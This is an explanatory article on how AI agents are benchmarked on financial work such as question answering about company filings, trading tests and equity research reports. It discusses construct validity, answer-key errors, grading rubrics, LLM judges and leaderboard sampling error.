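# How AI agents are tested on financial work: what trading, forecasting and question-answering benchmarks measure and miss

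## Financial tasks, AI agents and the scores used to compare them

Financial benchmarks for AI agents are standardized tests of how well AI systems do the work of analysts, traders, auditors and other finance professionals. Many consist of questions about company reports, each with one correct answer. Newer ones require a system to search for its own evidence, trade shares over weeks or months, or produce complete work such as an investment report with a recommendation. Developers usually publish a main score for each system, often the percentage of correct answers or the return on a portfolio. Readers use that score to decide which system is better and how much work to give it. How well the score supports either decision depends on what the test contained.

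### The work and its documents

*Large Language Model Agents in Finance* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) divides a financial institution into five departments. Data analysts turn raw feeds into structured records. Investment researchers, often just called analysts, study companies and estimate what their shares are worth. Traders buy and sell, portfolio managers decide how much of each asset to own, and risk managers watch for excessive losses and breaches of regulation. Auditors are independent accountants, usually from outside the institution, who examine a company's financial statements and give an opinion on whether they fairly present its position under the accounting rules.

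All of these people use much the same documents. Public companies in the United States file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, and anyone can read them in its online database, EDGAR. The annual report, Form 10-K, is the fullest. According to the SEC's *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, it covers the business, its main risks, management's discussion of the results, and the audited financial statements with their notes. The chief executive and chief financial officer certify the report, but the SEC does not vouch for its accuracy. Companies also file a shorter version, Form 10-Q, after each of the first three quarters of their fiscal year. In May 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed letting companies file a half-yearly Form 10-S instead of the 10-Q, and in late November Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms,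 Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) still described the change as a proposal.

Companies report bankruptcies, large acquisitions and auditors' resignations on Form 8-K, which they must generally file within four business days of the event, according to the SEC's *How to Read an 8-K*. They often first publish quarterly results in a press release attached to an 8-K and hold an earnings call, a conference call in which management discusses the results. The full statements follow in the 10-Q or 10-K, so a figure can be public some time before the filing from which a benchmark designer copies it. Share prices and news reports are the other usual sources of evidence.

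### Models, agents and harnesses

A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that generates a reply to a prompt. By itself it cannot look up today's share price or place an order. An agent is a language model placed in a program that lets it use tools, take several steps and act. The tools might be a search engine, a calculator, a code interpreter or a connection to a price database. *Agentic AI for Financial Applications* (Wu and Lepetit, 2026), a survey from the asset manager Amundi, describes an agent as working in a loop of observation, action and feedback.

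The harness, also called the agent architecture, is the program around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. Peng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Herculean*, a benchmark that covers four kinds of financial work, tested the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, in several harnesses on the same audit cases. Accuracy ranged from 15.92% to 46.77%, so reporting the top score without naming the harness would leave out a factor that nearly tripled it.

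### Four choices behind a benchmark

A benchmark is a set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring them, so that different systems are tested in the same way. Its designers choose the task, the information a system may use, the form of the answer or action, and the grader, which is the person or program that scores the output. The table shows these choices for a simple question about gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of what a company sells) and for two parts of *Herculean*.

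| | Gross margin question | Daily trading in *Herculean* | Weekly research in *Herculean* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find a company's gross margin for 2025 | Trade one share, such as Microsoft's, day after day | Assess one share every week |
| Information | The relevant pages of the 10-K | Prices, news and filings public by the previous trading day's close | Prices, news and filings up to the report date, with a list of comparable companies |
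| Answer or action | One percentage | Buy, sell or hold | An eight-part report and a rating from Strong Buy to Strong Sell |
| Grader | A program that compares the answer with the known figure | A program that computes gains and losses from actual prices | A language model that checks the report, and a program that computes what the ratings would have earned |

Small changes to any of these choices change what the test measures. A system given all of EDGAR has to find the right page before it can read and calculate, a step it skips if the designers supply the page. A system that answers "0.4" when the grading program expects "40%" may lose the point for formatting. In *Herculean*'s daily trading task, Peng and colleagues score "Hold" as owning nothing, although investors use the word to mean keeping a share they already own. An agent that answers "Hold" every day therefore earns zero, even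 if the share price rises.

Anthropic sorts graders into code, models and people. Code is fast, cheap and repeatable. It suits questions such as what a company's third-quarter revenue was, but it can reject a valid answer in an unexpected form. An investment report needs a human expert or an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, usually against a rubric (a list of criteria, each checked separately). Experts are slow and expensive, so designers often have them grade a sample to check whether the LLM judge can be trusted with the rest.

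### Measuring a portfolio

In a trading test, the grader calculates scores from the value of a portfolio over time. Suppose a portfolio starts at 100, rises to 110, falls to 99 and ends at 115. Its return, the change from start to end as a share of the starting value, is 115/100 − 1, or 15%. Its maximum drawdown, the largest fall from a peak to a later low as a share of that peak, is (110 − 99)/110, or 10%. At the low, the portfolio was only 1% below its starting value, but an investor who bought in at the peak would have lost 10%.

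The Sharpe ratio relates gains to how bumpy they were:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − risk-free rate) / standard deviation of returns

The risk-free rate is the return on a safe asset such as short-term government debt, and the standard deviation measures how widely the returns spread around their average. The example portfolio returned +10%, −10% and about +16.2% over three periods. These returns average 5.4% and have a standard deviation of 13.7%, so the Sharpe ratio is 0.39 per period if the risk-free rate is zero. Analysts usually annualize the ratio by multiplying it by the square root of the number of periods in a year; if each period is a month, 0.39 becomes about 1.36. A portfolio that went from 100 to 105 to 110 to 115 would also return 15%, but with no drawdown and a Sharpe ratio of about 21 per period. No real strategy sustains a ratio that high, which results here from using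 only three observations. Short trading tests have a milder version of the same problem.

A return also needs a baseline for comparison. The usual one is buy-and-hold, which means buying the asset at the start and keeping it until the end. If a share rose from 100 to 120 while an agent trading it turned 100 into 115, the investor would have earned more by simply holding the share. Beating buy-and-hold does not prove skill, because part of the return can come from exposure, which means holding the market or a known style of stock. Only the remainder, called alpha, is evidence of skill.

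Trading tests come in two forms. A backtest replays past market data to show what a strategy would have earned. In a live arena, agents trade the present market with real or simulated money. The difference matters because a model's training data may already describe what happened in the markets before its training cutoff, the date after which that data holds little or nothing. Look-ahead is any use of information that was not yet public on the date of the decision being tested, whether it comes from the model's training or from the data the test supplies.

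Peng and colleagues tested agents both ways, first on a replay of January to March 2026 and then live from August 3 to September 30. In the replay, they dated each filing by the day it reached EDGAR rather than the fiscal period it covers. A company whose year ends in December publishes its 10-K weeks later, so an agent making a decision for January 2 should not see it. The live test has less risk of exposing agents to future information, but it runs in real time, and two months yielded 42 trading days.

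### From a question to a whole job

A hypothetical company with revenue of $500 million in 2025 and direct costs of $300 million has a gross margin of (500 − 300)/500, or 40%. A test that supplies the income statement, asks for the margin and stores "40%" as the correct answer is called static question answering, because the question, source material and answer are all fixed in advance. According to *FrontierFinance* (2026), which presents a benchmark for investment research, most public finance tests concentrate on work of this kind, such as retrieving a reported figure or computing a ratio from a table. These tests are cheap and can be graded exactly. They are also useful because errors in basic figures carry into the rest of an analysis. But a model trained on a real company's filing may recall the number instead of working it out.

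An agent given a search tool instead of the income statement has to find the company's filings, open the 10-K for the right fiscal year, notice whether the company later restated its figures, pick out the two lines and divide. It has many more ways to fail, but there is still one correct answer, so the same program can grade it.

"Should we hold this stock?" calls for a recommendation, and the 40% margin is only one of many inputs. If the margin was 43% the year before, an analyst wants to know why it fell. She reads management's discussion in the 10-K, where the company may blame discounts or more expensive materials. She listens to the earnings call for what management expects next, and looks at competitors to see whether the whole industry had a bad year. The share price may already have fallen enough to reflect all of this. The recommendation also depends on the client, since a pension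 fund that plans to own the shares for ten years and a trader whose performance will be reviewed in March can reasonably decide differently on the same facts.

A workflow is a complete piece of professional work like this, from finding evidence to committing to a decision or producing a deliverable. Early mistakes affect the later steps. For example, an agent that opens the wrong year's filing can write a well-argued report about an outdated margin.

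Wu and Lepetit describe a shift in finance from using language models for separate jobs, such as summarizing documents and answering questions, to using them as agents that break a goal into steps. Benchmarks have not fully kept up. *FORCE-Bench* (2026) reports that existing ones rarely cover work that combines a company's internal business records with outside financial sources. In *FINCosmos*, Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that even tests of larger jobs leave out some of the difficulty, because the designers state the request in full, supply the data or control the timeline. In their own benchmark, a simulated investor reveals the details of a strategy only when the agent asks. The agent must then find data on the web and build its own backtest, without using information that was unavailable at the time being simulated.

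More realistic tasks are harder to grade. A benchmark can't come with a correct answer to "Should we hold this stock?", and the later share price is a poor substitute because a stock can fall for reasons no one had grounds to expect, even after a careful recommendation to hold it.

### Whether a score measures the ability in its name

Construct validity is the degree to which a benchmark score supports claims about the ability its designers meant to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers needed to assess traits they could not observe directly, such as personality. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for a phenomenon. In the benchmark GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is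 an exact match with the right answer. Keller, Steed and Bergman, in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from the US standards agency NIST, warn that people often claim more than they measured, for example by reporting accuracy on mathematics problems as mathematical reasoning.

The same thing easily happens in finance. A system that answers 95% of questions like the one about gross margin can find figures and do arithmetic under the conditions of the test. Calling this "financial analysis" implies that the system can also explain why the margin fell, which none of the questions covered. Similarly, a 15% return states exactly how a portfolio performed, but describing it as "trading skill" adds the claim that the agent would do well again in other months and with other shares.

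Researchers can check such claims by asking whether the tasks cover all the important parts of the ability, or whether the score predicts performance in real use. They can also compare benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks. If their scores correlate no more closely with each other than with scores on geography or history trivia, there is little reason to think that they measure anything specifically mathematical. By the same reasoning, the rankings from two equity research tests should resemble each other more than either resembles the ranking from a history test.

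Benchmarks are often published without evidence that they measure what they claim to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of this construct validity, 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review covers all subjects and stops at 2024, so it provides little direct evidence about newer financial agents. Tests of whole workflows partly address the lack of realism, but a realistic task can still be a narrow sample. *Herculean*'s trading test uses real prices for Microsoft, Tesla, Apple and Nvidia. A good score is much better evidence about trading those four heavily followed American shares in 2026 than about trading bonds, small companies or during a market panic.

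## Answering questions about financial documents

Static question answering is the simplest way to test a language model on financial work. Recent models do so well on several of these tests that flaws in the answer keys can account for much of the remaining error.

### FinQA, from report page to score

*FinQA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) is a widely used set of 8,281 questions about pages from the reports of large American companies. The researchers hired eleven people with professional finance backgrounds to write the questions. They first removed pages with more than one table, and tables with over 20 rows or complicated nested headings. For each remaining page, an annotator wrote a question that required a calculation, set out the calculation as a short program, and marked the sentences and table rows that held the necessary numbers.

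One item uses a page from the annual report of Garmin, which makes navigation devices. The question is how the number of employee shares that vested (became fully the employees' own) changed from 2005 to 2006. The page doesn't give the number of shares. Its text gives their total value, $9,413 in 2006 and $8,249 in 2005 (presumably in thousands), and its table gives the average value of an option, $20.01 and $9.48. The program divides one by the other for each year and subtracts:

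divide(9413, 20.01), divide(8249, 9.48), subtract(#0, #1)

Here #0 and #1 stand for the results of the first two steps, 470.4 and 870.1, so the answer is −399.7, or about 400,000 fewer shares.

Chen and colleagues score a system in two ways. Execution accuracy compares the system's final number with the dataset's answer. Program accuracy checks whether the system's steps are mathematically equivalent to the annotator's, because a system can reach the right number by a wrong method. In one of their examples, the task is to find the percentage change in the total value of certain shares. The annotator multiplied the number of shares by their average value in each year, while the model compared only the numbers of shares, 762 and 713. Both methods give −6.4%, but only because the average value happened to be $42 in both years.

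The Garmin item has a different weakness. Its table gives the value of options granted in each year, but options usually vest over several years, so many of those that vested in 2006 would have come from earlier grants with lower values. Dividing by the 2006 grant value therefore doesn't give an accurate count of the shares that vested. Systems get credit for reproducing the annotator's method, so one that raised this objection instead would lose the point.

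In 2021 the best system reached 61.2% execution accuracy, against 91.2% for finance professionals and 50.7% for untrained online workers.

### Whole filings and pooled tests

FinQA gives the model the page it needs to answer each question. *FinanceBench* (Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, 2023) uses whole filings instead, with 10,231 questions about 40 American companies. A typical question asks for Boeing's cost of goods sold in fiscal 2022 ($63,078 million). Most research uses a free sample of 150 questions. The filings for that sample average 143 pages, according to *AgenticRAG* (2026).

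Islam and colleagues ran the same questions in five set-ups. In the "closed-book" set-up, the model saw no document, and in the "oracle" set-up, it received the page with the evidence. In the other three, it searched an index of one filing, searched an index of about 360 filings, or received the entire filing in its prompt. The gap between the oracle and search results shows how much worse a system does when it has to find the passage itself. The best-known early result, now only of historical interest, is that GPT-4-Turbo with a search index answered wrongly or refused to answer 81% of the time.

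*FinBen* (Xie, Han and colleagues, 2024) pools 42 existing datasets covering 24 tasks, although *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) counts 36 datasets. The tasks range from extracting information to forecasting and making trading decisions. An average over such different tasks is hard to interpret, so the results for individual tasks are more useful.

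### Where recent models stand

*FINESSE-Bench* (Stanishevskii, Zmitrovich and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models on FinQA, its conversational successor ConvFinQA, and TAT-QA, a 2021 set that also mixes tables and text. It added new questions modelled on professional exams, including the three-level Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exams for investment analysts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any of these.

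| Model | FinQA | ConvFinQA | TAT-QA | CFA-style Level II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.7 | 90.9 | 95.9 | 91.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 81.8 | 90.3 | 95.4 | 91.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.2 | 91.9 | 94.7 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3-8B (small, general) | 75.7 | 84.3 | 92.2 | 56.7 |
| Fin-R1 (small, built for finance) | 77.4 | 86.0 | 91.1 | 38.9 |

Fin-R1 scores about five points below Claude Sonnet 4.6 on FinQA, but 53 points below it on the Level II questions. Older test sets like FinQA no longer reliably separate strong models from weak ones, so a buyer who looked only at FinQA might think the two models are nearly interchangeable.

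*Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six recent reasoning models on 980 mock exam questions, and all six passed all three levels. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 97.6% on Level I, which consists of separate multiple-choice questions, and GPT-5 scored 94.3% on Level II, where the questions concern a described case. Level III adds written answers, on which Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 92.0%. The errors clustered in a few topics. The models made almost none in quantitative methods, but even the best of them missed about a fifth of the ethics questions on Level II. On Level III, GPT-5 missed 9 of 12 questions on performance measurement and Gemini 3.0 Pro missed 8.

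A "pass" here is an estimate, because the CFA Institute does not publish its pass mark, as *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (2025) points out, and researchers choose their own. Patel and colleagues required an average of 63% on Level III, while *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (2025) required 65%. The leading models score well above both marks. Scores on the written answers are less certain, because another language model graded them and such graders tend to favour long answers.

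### Is data extraction saturated?

A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the ceiling that it no longer separates good systems from better ones. *FrontierFinance* describes financial data extraction as largely saturated, but gives no scores on the older sets to support this. Stanishevskii and colleagues' results support it for TAT-QA, where most models score between 91% and 96%. On FinQA, however, scores have bunched together well below the 91% that human experts reached.

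In *FrontierFinance*, three LLM judges compared FinanceBench's questions with those of other benchmarks, and all 150 ranked in the easiest third of the difficulty scale. This is only indirect evidence about current models' performance, because the comparison did not measure how many of the questions they answer correctly. Researchers also still use FinanceBench to compare harnesses, as *Bad Genius* (2026) did with GPT-5.4.

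The saturation claim also depends on what counts as extraction. On *FrontierFinance*'s own extraction tasks, the best system met only 59.5% of the grading criteria. One of those tasks requires the operating metrics of three BP divisions over six years and has 76 criteria. Models can now reliably pick a figure from a page they are given, but collecting a complete set of figures from many documents is much harder, and the older benchmarks barely test it.

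### Five abilities in one number

To answer a FinanceBench question, a system must find the passage, read the table correctly, choose the right line, and calculate. It should also decline if the answer isn't there. A single accuracy figure doesn't show which of these five steps a system gets wrong. If the steps were independent, a system that was 97% reliable at each would score about 86% overall. A system that found the right passage only 86% of the time but was perfect at the other four would score the same, though its developers would need to improve only how it finds passages.

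When Chen and colleagues gave their 2021 system the right facts instead of making it search the page, accuracy rose from 61.2% to 70.0%, so better search alone would still have left 30% of the answers wrong. *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* (2025) later reviewed 100 errors on FinQA and traced only 9 to missing facts. Search matters more in long filings. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) notes that cash-flow tables often run over several pages, so a keyword search can find half of the table and miss the header.

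Many failures in *FinanceComplexQA* (2026) occurred after the system had found relevant evidence. It read the wrong row of the right table, or found the right company but used the wrong period. Another common mistake, which human annotators also make, is to take one division's figure as the figure for the whole company. These errors are hard to spot because the wrong number also appears in the filing.

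*FinanceReasoning* (Tang, E and colleagues, 2025) sorted 80 failures of the model DeepSeek-R1 on questions that supplied all the data. Of these, 32 were calculation errors (including rounding, units and signs), 21 came from using a wrong formula, 20 from misreading the question, and 7 from picking out a wrong number. DeepSeek-R1 is now an old model, and the near-absence of quantitative errors on the CFA mock exams suggests that models have since become better at calculating.

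Every FinQA question has an answer on the page, so the benchmark doesn't penalize a system that never declines to answer. FinanceBench includes some questions that don't apply to the company, such as one about inventory for a firm that holds none, but its headline figure of 81% combines refusals with wrong answers. An analyst who gets a refusal will go back to the filing, but she may use a plausible wrong number in her valuation. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* reports hallucinations separately from accuracy, with a human baseline of 82.8% correct and 2.8% hallucinated.

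### When the answer key is wrong

Tang and colleagues also rechecked the questions in two test sets, one derived from FinQA and the other from TAT-QA. In the FinQA version, 6.9% of the stored answers were wrong and another 7.3% of the questions were ambiguous. In the TAT-QA version, 6.6% of the answers were wrong and another 3.1% of the questions were ambiguous. One ambiguous question asked for "the range of" some values, which could mean 70.18 to 81.05 or the difference, 10.87.

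They then corrected the questions, specified units, signs and decimal places, and tightened the tolerance for numerical answers from 1% to 0.2%. Despite the stricter tolerance, DeepSeek-R1's score on the FinQA version rose from 60.9% to 87.4%. The corrections affected only 14% of the questions, so they can't explain the whole rise. Most of the rest probably came from telling models what form of answer to give. The low ceiling on FinQA scores therefore seems to be at least partly an artefact of the test.

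When an answer is marked wrong, it can be hard to tell whether the model or the answer key is at fault. *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* reviewed 100 FinQA errors and attributed only 7 to the key or the question. But in one case it counted as a logical error, the model gave a signed difference and the key expected an absolute one. Another reviewer might reasonably have called that question ambiguous.

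A grading tolerance can be too loose or too strict. For Boeing's cost of goods sold, a 1% margin accepts any figure within about $631 million of the right one, which is wide enough to accept a similar but incorrect line item. A 0.2% margin narrows this to $126 million, but it also rejects answers that differ only because of harmless rounding. In the Garmin item, rounding the two option values to $20.0 and $9.5 changes the answer from −399.7 to −397.7, a 0.5% difference that only the 1% margin accepts.

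Newer sets often get more checking before release. *FinMMDocR* (2025) discarded 159 of 759 draft questions and revised 494 of the remaining 600, correcting the solution code in 80 of them. For *Recognition Is Not Grounding* (2026), two experts reviewed a tenth of the items, and their corrections changed scores on those items by at most 1.4 percentage points. *Enhancing Q&A with Domain-Specific Fine-Tuning and Iterative Reasoning* (2024) had to drop 9 of the 150 public questions in FinanceBench, an older set, because the source documents were missing or the links were broken.

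### Questions a model may have seen

FinQA's questions and answers have been public since 2021 and FinanceBench's sample since 2023, so later models may have trained on them. An easy check is a closed-book run, in which the model answers without the filing. A model that still gives Boeing's exact costs must have learned the figure in training, but the check can't show whether it memorized the test question or read the filing there. Private questions are a better safeguard, and Islam and colleagues license the full FinanceBench set instead of publishing it.

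Another option is to keep writing new tests. *JFinBench* (2026) uses the 2026 editions of six Japanese certification exams, and two leading models still scored between 96% and 100% on every exam except the one for tax accountants. This makes memorized questions a much less likely explanation for high exam scores in general, though leakage is still possible because developers may have continued training the models after their stated cutoffs.

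### What fixed questions are good for

Writing all of FinQA cost less than $17,000, at about $2 a question, and a developer can rerun it after every change to a model. Anyone can settle a disputed answer by opening the filing. The annotated evidence and programs also help a developer find which step failed, which is much harder with a 20-page research report. Islam and colleagues intended FinanceBench as a minimum standard, and that is the best way to use it. A system must be able to find Boeing's costs before it is ready to value the company, but that ability alone may not be enough.

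The questions leave out most of the work an analyst does before and after looking up a fact. The system doesn't choose what to ask, and the question usually names the company and the year. FinQA supplies the page, and each FinanceBench question needs only one filing, so a system never has to reconcile a restated figure with the original or make two companies' accounts comparable. It also doesn't have to decide which facts matter to a particular client or change its view when new results arrive. The questions rarely require an explanation. Of the 141 usable FinanceBench questions, 53 require a single figure and 2 require the main reasons behind a change.

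## Equity research with open-ended search

*FrontierFinance* includes the query "What has driven the slowdown in Intel's revenues over the past two years?" The agent gets the question, a date (18 May 2025) and some tools. It has to choose the filings, work out which two years the question covers and judge when it has read enough. It then has to write an explanation, which can't be graded against a single figure.

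Some models skipped the search and typed web addresses from memory. More than a quarter of the pages Claude Fable 5 tried to open were on sites that had not come up in its searches, and these addresses failed much more often than those it found by searching.

Most benchmarks of this kind open up the search but keep a fixed answer. *FrontierFinance* opens up both.

### The Finance Agent Benchmark

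For *Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Nashold and colleagues, 2025), experts from banks, hedge funds and private equity firms wrote 537 questions in nine categories. The questions range in difficulty from finding a reported figure, such as Salesforce's quarterly revenue, to estimating how much Amazon could spend on acquisitions. Every model used the same harness, which had four tools: Google search, EDGAR search, a tool that saved the text of a web page, and one that let the model query the saved text.

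One question is how gross profit per car changed at Carvana, a used-car dealer, between 2019 and 2024. The expert answered that it rose from $2,852 to $7,196, or 20.3% a year, because of greater efficiency and new products such as financing fees. Bigeard and colleagues split this answer into five checks (two figures, a growth rate and two reasons), which an LLM judge applied separately. A sixth check was for anything that contradicted the expert's answer.

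The best model at launch, OpenAI's o3, scored 46.8%. It took about three minutes and cost $3.79 per question, while the experts took 17 minutes and cost $25.66. Bigeard and colleagues concluded that models were well behind experts but did not publish the experts' accuracy, so the size of the gap is unknown.

Vals AI, the evaluation company behind the benchmark, released a cleaned-up edition, *Finance Agent v1.1*, on which Claude Opus 4.7 had reached 64.37% by May 2026. It also built a harder edition, *Finance Agent v2* (2026), with 927 questions, a calculator and a source of share prices. Each question has weighted checks, and an answer that fails any check marked as a "dealbreaker" gets nothing. The main score gives partial credit for the other checks, while a stricter score counts only perfect answers. According to AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks*, the leading model in August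 2026 had a main score of 60.6% and a stricter score of 50.9%. In June the best scores by category were above 70% for analysing earnings, but no higher than 23% for building financial models or working out what buyers had paid in past takeovers.

Version 2.1 is current. The table shows six of the models on Vals AI's *Finance Agent* leaderboard of 19 November 2026.

| Rank | Model | Score | Cost per question |
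|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.47% | $4.83 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Neon | 68.56% | $5.85 |
| 3 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.85% | $8.91 |
| 6 | Inkling 2 Small | 67.54% | $0.18 |
| 20 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 62.93% | $0.47 |
| 27 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 60.75% | $7.98 |

The top twenty models are within seven points of each other. If version 2.1 has 450 test questions, as version 2 did, Fable 5.2 leads Gemini 4 Neon by about four questions. If each answer is either right or wrong, the sampling error of a 69% score on 450 questions is √(0.69 × 0.31 / 450), or about 2.2 points, so a different model could easily come first on another 450 questions of the same kind. In version 2, Vals AI ran each model three times, which reduces the effect of chance differences between runs but doesn't account for chance in the choice of questions. The leading models differ much more clearly in cost. Inkling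 2 Small scored 0.3 points less than Claude Opus 5.5 at about a fiftieth of the price.

GPT-6.2 Astra's low rank is harder to explain by chance. It scored 8.7 points below Fable 5.2, nearly three times the sampling error of the difference. Yet in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reported that the two roughly tied on its general index, which combines many benchmarks. Such an index can hide a weakness in one subject, but the gap could also come from how well a model suits Vals AI's harness, or from small habits, such as rounding, that dealbreakers penalize heavily. No OpenAI model ranked in the top twenty, which suggests a cause common to the whole family.

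Another benchmark gives some reason to doubt that the cause is a general weakness in finance. *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 230 requests from real users, most of them in Chinese. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.3 out of 100, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored at most 84.9 across four harnesses. On Vals AI's leaderboard, Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by more than seven points. Since the rankings disagree about two leading models, a buyer should not treat either as a measure of overall ability in finance.

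### Long reports and long derivations

For *FrontierFinance*, former analysts and investment bankers wrote 220 queries and 11,543 yes-or-no criteria, an average of 52 per query. A query's score is the share of its criteria that the agent's report meets. The final score is the average over queries, so a query with 300 criteria counts the same as one with seven.

A system made by Samaya AI, the company that built the benchmark, had the highest score in August 2026, at 56.0%. Claude Fable 5 scored 49.2%, and Kimi K3, the best open-weight model, scored 46.4% at less than a quarter of Fable's cost. Samaya's system did best on earnings calls and similar events, with 75.1% against Fable's 63.9%. Other models led in the two hardest areas. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score on research into whole industries, at 40.9%, and Kimi K3 had the best score on screening the market for companies that fit a theme,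 at 36.9%.

Although the queries are open-ended, 74% of the criteria cover specific facts and only 4.8% cover analysis or interpretation. The Intel list starts with the company's 2023 and 2024 revenue and the decline in its notebook and desktop volumes. A high score is therefore better evidence that an agent collects facts thoroughly than that it explains them well.

Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026) kept fixed answers in *BigFinanceBench* but also graded the work that led to them. Fifty-two finance professionals wrote 928 questions with 15,656 weighted grading criteria, and the judges saw the agent's searches and calculations as well as its answer. In June, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each earned 58.8% of the available points and got 41.5% and 44.3% of final answers right, respectively. By 3 August, according to AllMind, the leader had earned 67.1% of the points and got 53.4% of final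 answers right.

Wang and colleagues also analysed the runs in which the agent found every input and chose every definition correctly. In those runs, nine of the ten models earned between 84% and 88% of the points for calculation. The models differed much more in how often they got all the inputs and definitions right, which Claude Opus 4.7 did in 440 runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 181. Most of the difference between models therefore came from finding and defining the inputs, a step that FinQA removes by supplying the page.

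Two benchmarks from 2025 are useful mainly because they include human scores. *FinSearchComp* (Hu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) has 635 questions of three kinds: current figures such as IBM's latest closing price, past figures from filings, and investigations such as finding the month of the S&P 500's largest rise since 2010. For current figures, a program fetches the right answer from a data feed. In August 2025, Grok 4 scored 68.9% on the global questions, compared with 75.0% for finance experts using search tools. On the questions about Greater China, every system was at least 34 points behind the experts.

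*FinGAIA* (Zeng, Lou and colleagues, 2025) contains 407 tasks from Chinese finance, covering banking, insurance, fund management and securities. The tasks range from reading customer data to allocating a portfolio, which can take about ten steps and several tools. ChatGPT's research agent scored 48.9%, and human experts scored 84.7%. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this gap doesn't describe current models.

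### Grading one answer step by step

A question in *BigFinanceBench* concerns Udemy, which sells online courses. It asks how fast the annual recurring revenue of its business division would grow over the next year under two assumptions. The division keeps revenue from existing customers at the rate it currently achieves with large customers, and new customers add $25 million. The agent has to find two figures, current recurring revenue ($527.2 million) and the retention rate for large customers (97%), and then calculate:

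527.2 × 0.97 + 25 = 536.38, and 536.38 / 527.2 − 1 = 1.74%

The table applies the rubric to two hypothetical agents. Agent A mistakenly uses the division's overall retention rate of 93% and reports a fall of 2.26%. Agent B does everything correctly but gives its final answer as 1.7%, although the question asks for two decimal places.

| Criterion | Points | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current recurring revenue is $527.20 million | 1 | 1 | 1 |
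| Large-customer retention rate is 97% | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Multiplies revenue by that rate | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Retained revenue is $511.38 million | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| New customers add $25 million | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adds retained and new revenue | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Next year's revenue is $536.38 million | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Increase is $9.18 million | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Growth is 1.74% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 32 | 4 | 22 |

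(Wang and colleagues list the increase at one point in one place and three in another. Only three gives their stated total of 32.)

If only the final answer counted, both agents would score zero. Under the rubric, Agent B scores 69%, which is fair for sound work with a rounding error at the end. Agent A scores 12.5%, although it made only one mistake and its method was otherwise right, because most of the later criteria require exact values that depend on the 97%. A low rubric score can therefore mean many errors or one early error, and a developer has to read the individual criteria to find out which.

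In a real run, Claude Opus 4.7 earned all 32 points. After failing twice to open pages on Udemy's website, it found the same press release attached to an 8-K on EDGAR and did the arithmetic in Python. Its search results had shown both retention rates, so it could easily have made Agent A's mistake.

### Using language models as judges

The main argument for LLM judges is that they can give far more verdicts than experts could. *FrontierFinance* tested 14 systems against 11,543 criteria with three judges each, which comes to about 485,000 verdicts. A rubric also makes the judge's job easier, because checking whether a report gives Intel's 2024 revenue as $53.1 billion takes much less expertise than deciding whether the report is good.

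How much the judges can be trusted depends on whose verdicts theirs have been compared with. In the table, Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

| Benchmark | Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *FinSearchComp* | LLM judge with human labels | 91.5% to 99.8%, depending on the task |
| *AgenticFinBench* | LLM judge with senior finance experts | 87.1% on criteria that earn points, 84.8% on those that lose them |
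| *BigFinanceBench* | Two LLM judges with each other, on final answers | Kappa of 0.95 to 0.97 |
| *FrontierFinance* | Three LLM judges with a panel of nine | "Closely matched" |

*FinSearchComp*'s judge mostly compared short answers with a known figure or range, which explains the high agreement. *AgenticFinBench*'s judge had harder decisions to make, and it agreed with the experts about as often (86.4%) as the experts agreed with each other (85.4%). The other two comparisons are weaker evidence, since language models may agree with each other because they make the same mistakes.

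The choice of judge can change a ranking even when the judges nearly always agree on final answers. In *BigFinanceBench*, GPT-5.5 came first on rubric points when Claude Opus 4.7 was the judge and third when Gemini 3.1 Pro was. Favouritism towards the judge's own family doesn't explain this, since the Claude judge's scores were higher than the Gemini judge's by 5.3 points for GPT-5.5 but by only 1.9 for Claude itself. Wang and colleagues sensibly average the two judges' scores, but this leaves three models within 0.3 points of each other and no meaningful winner.

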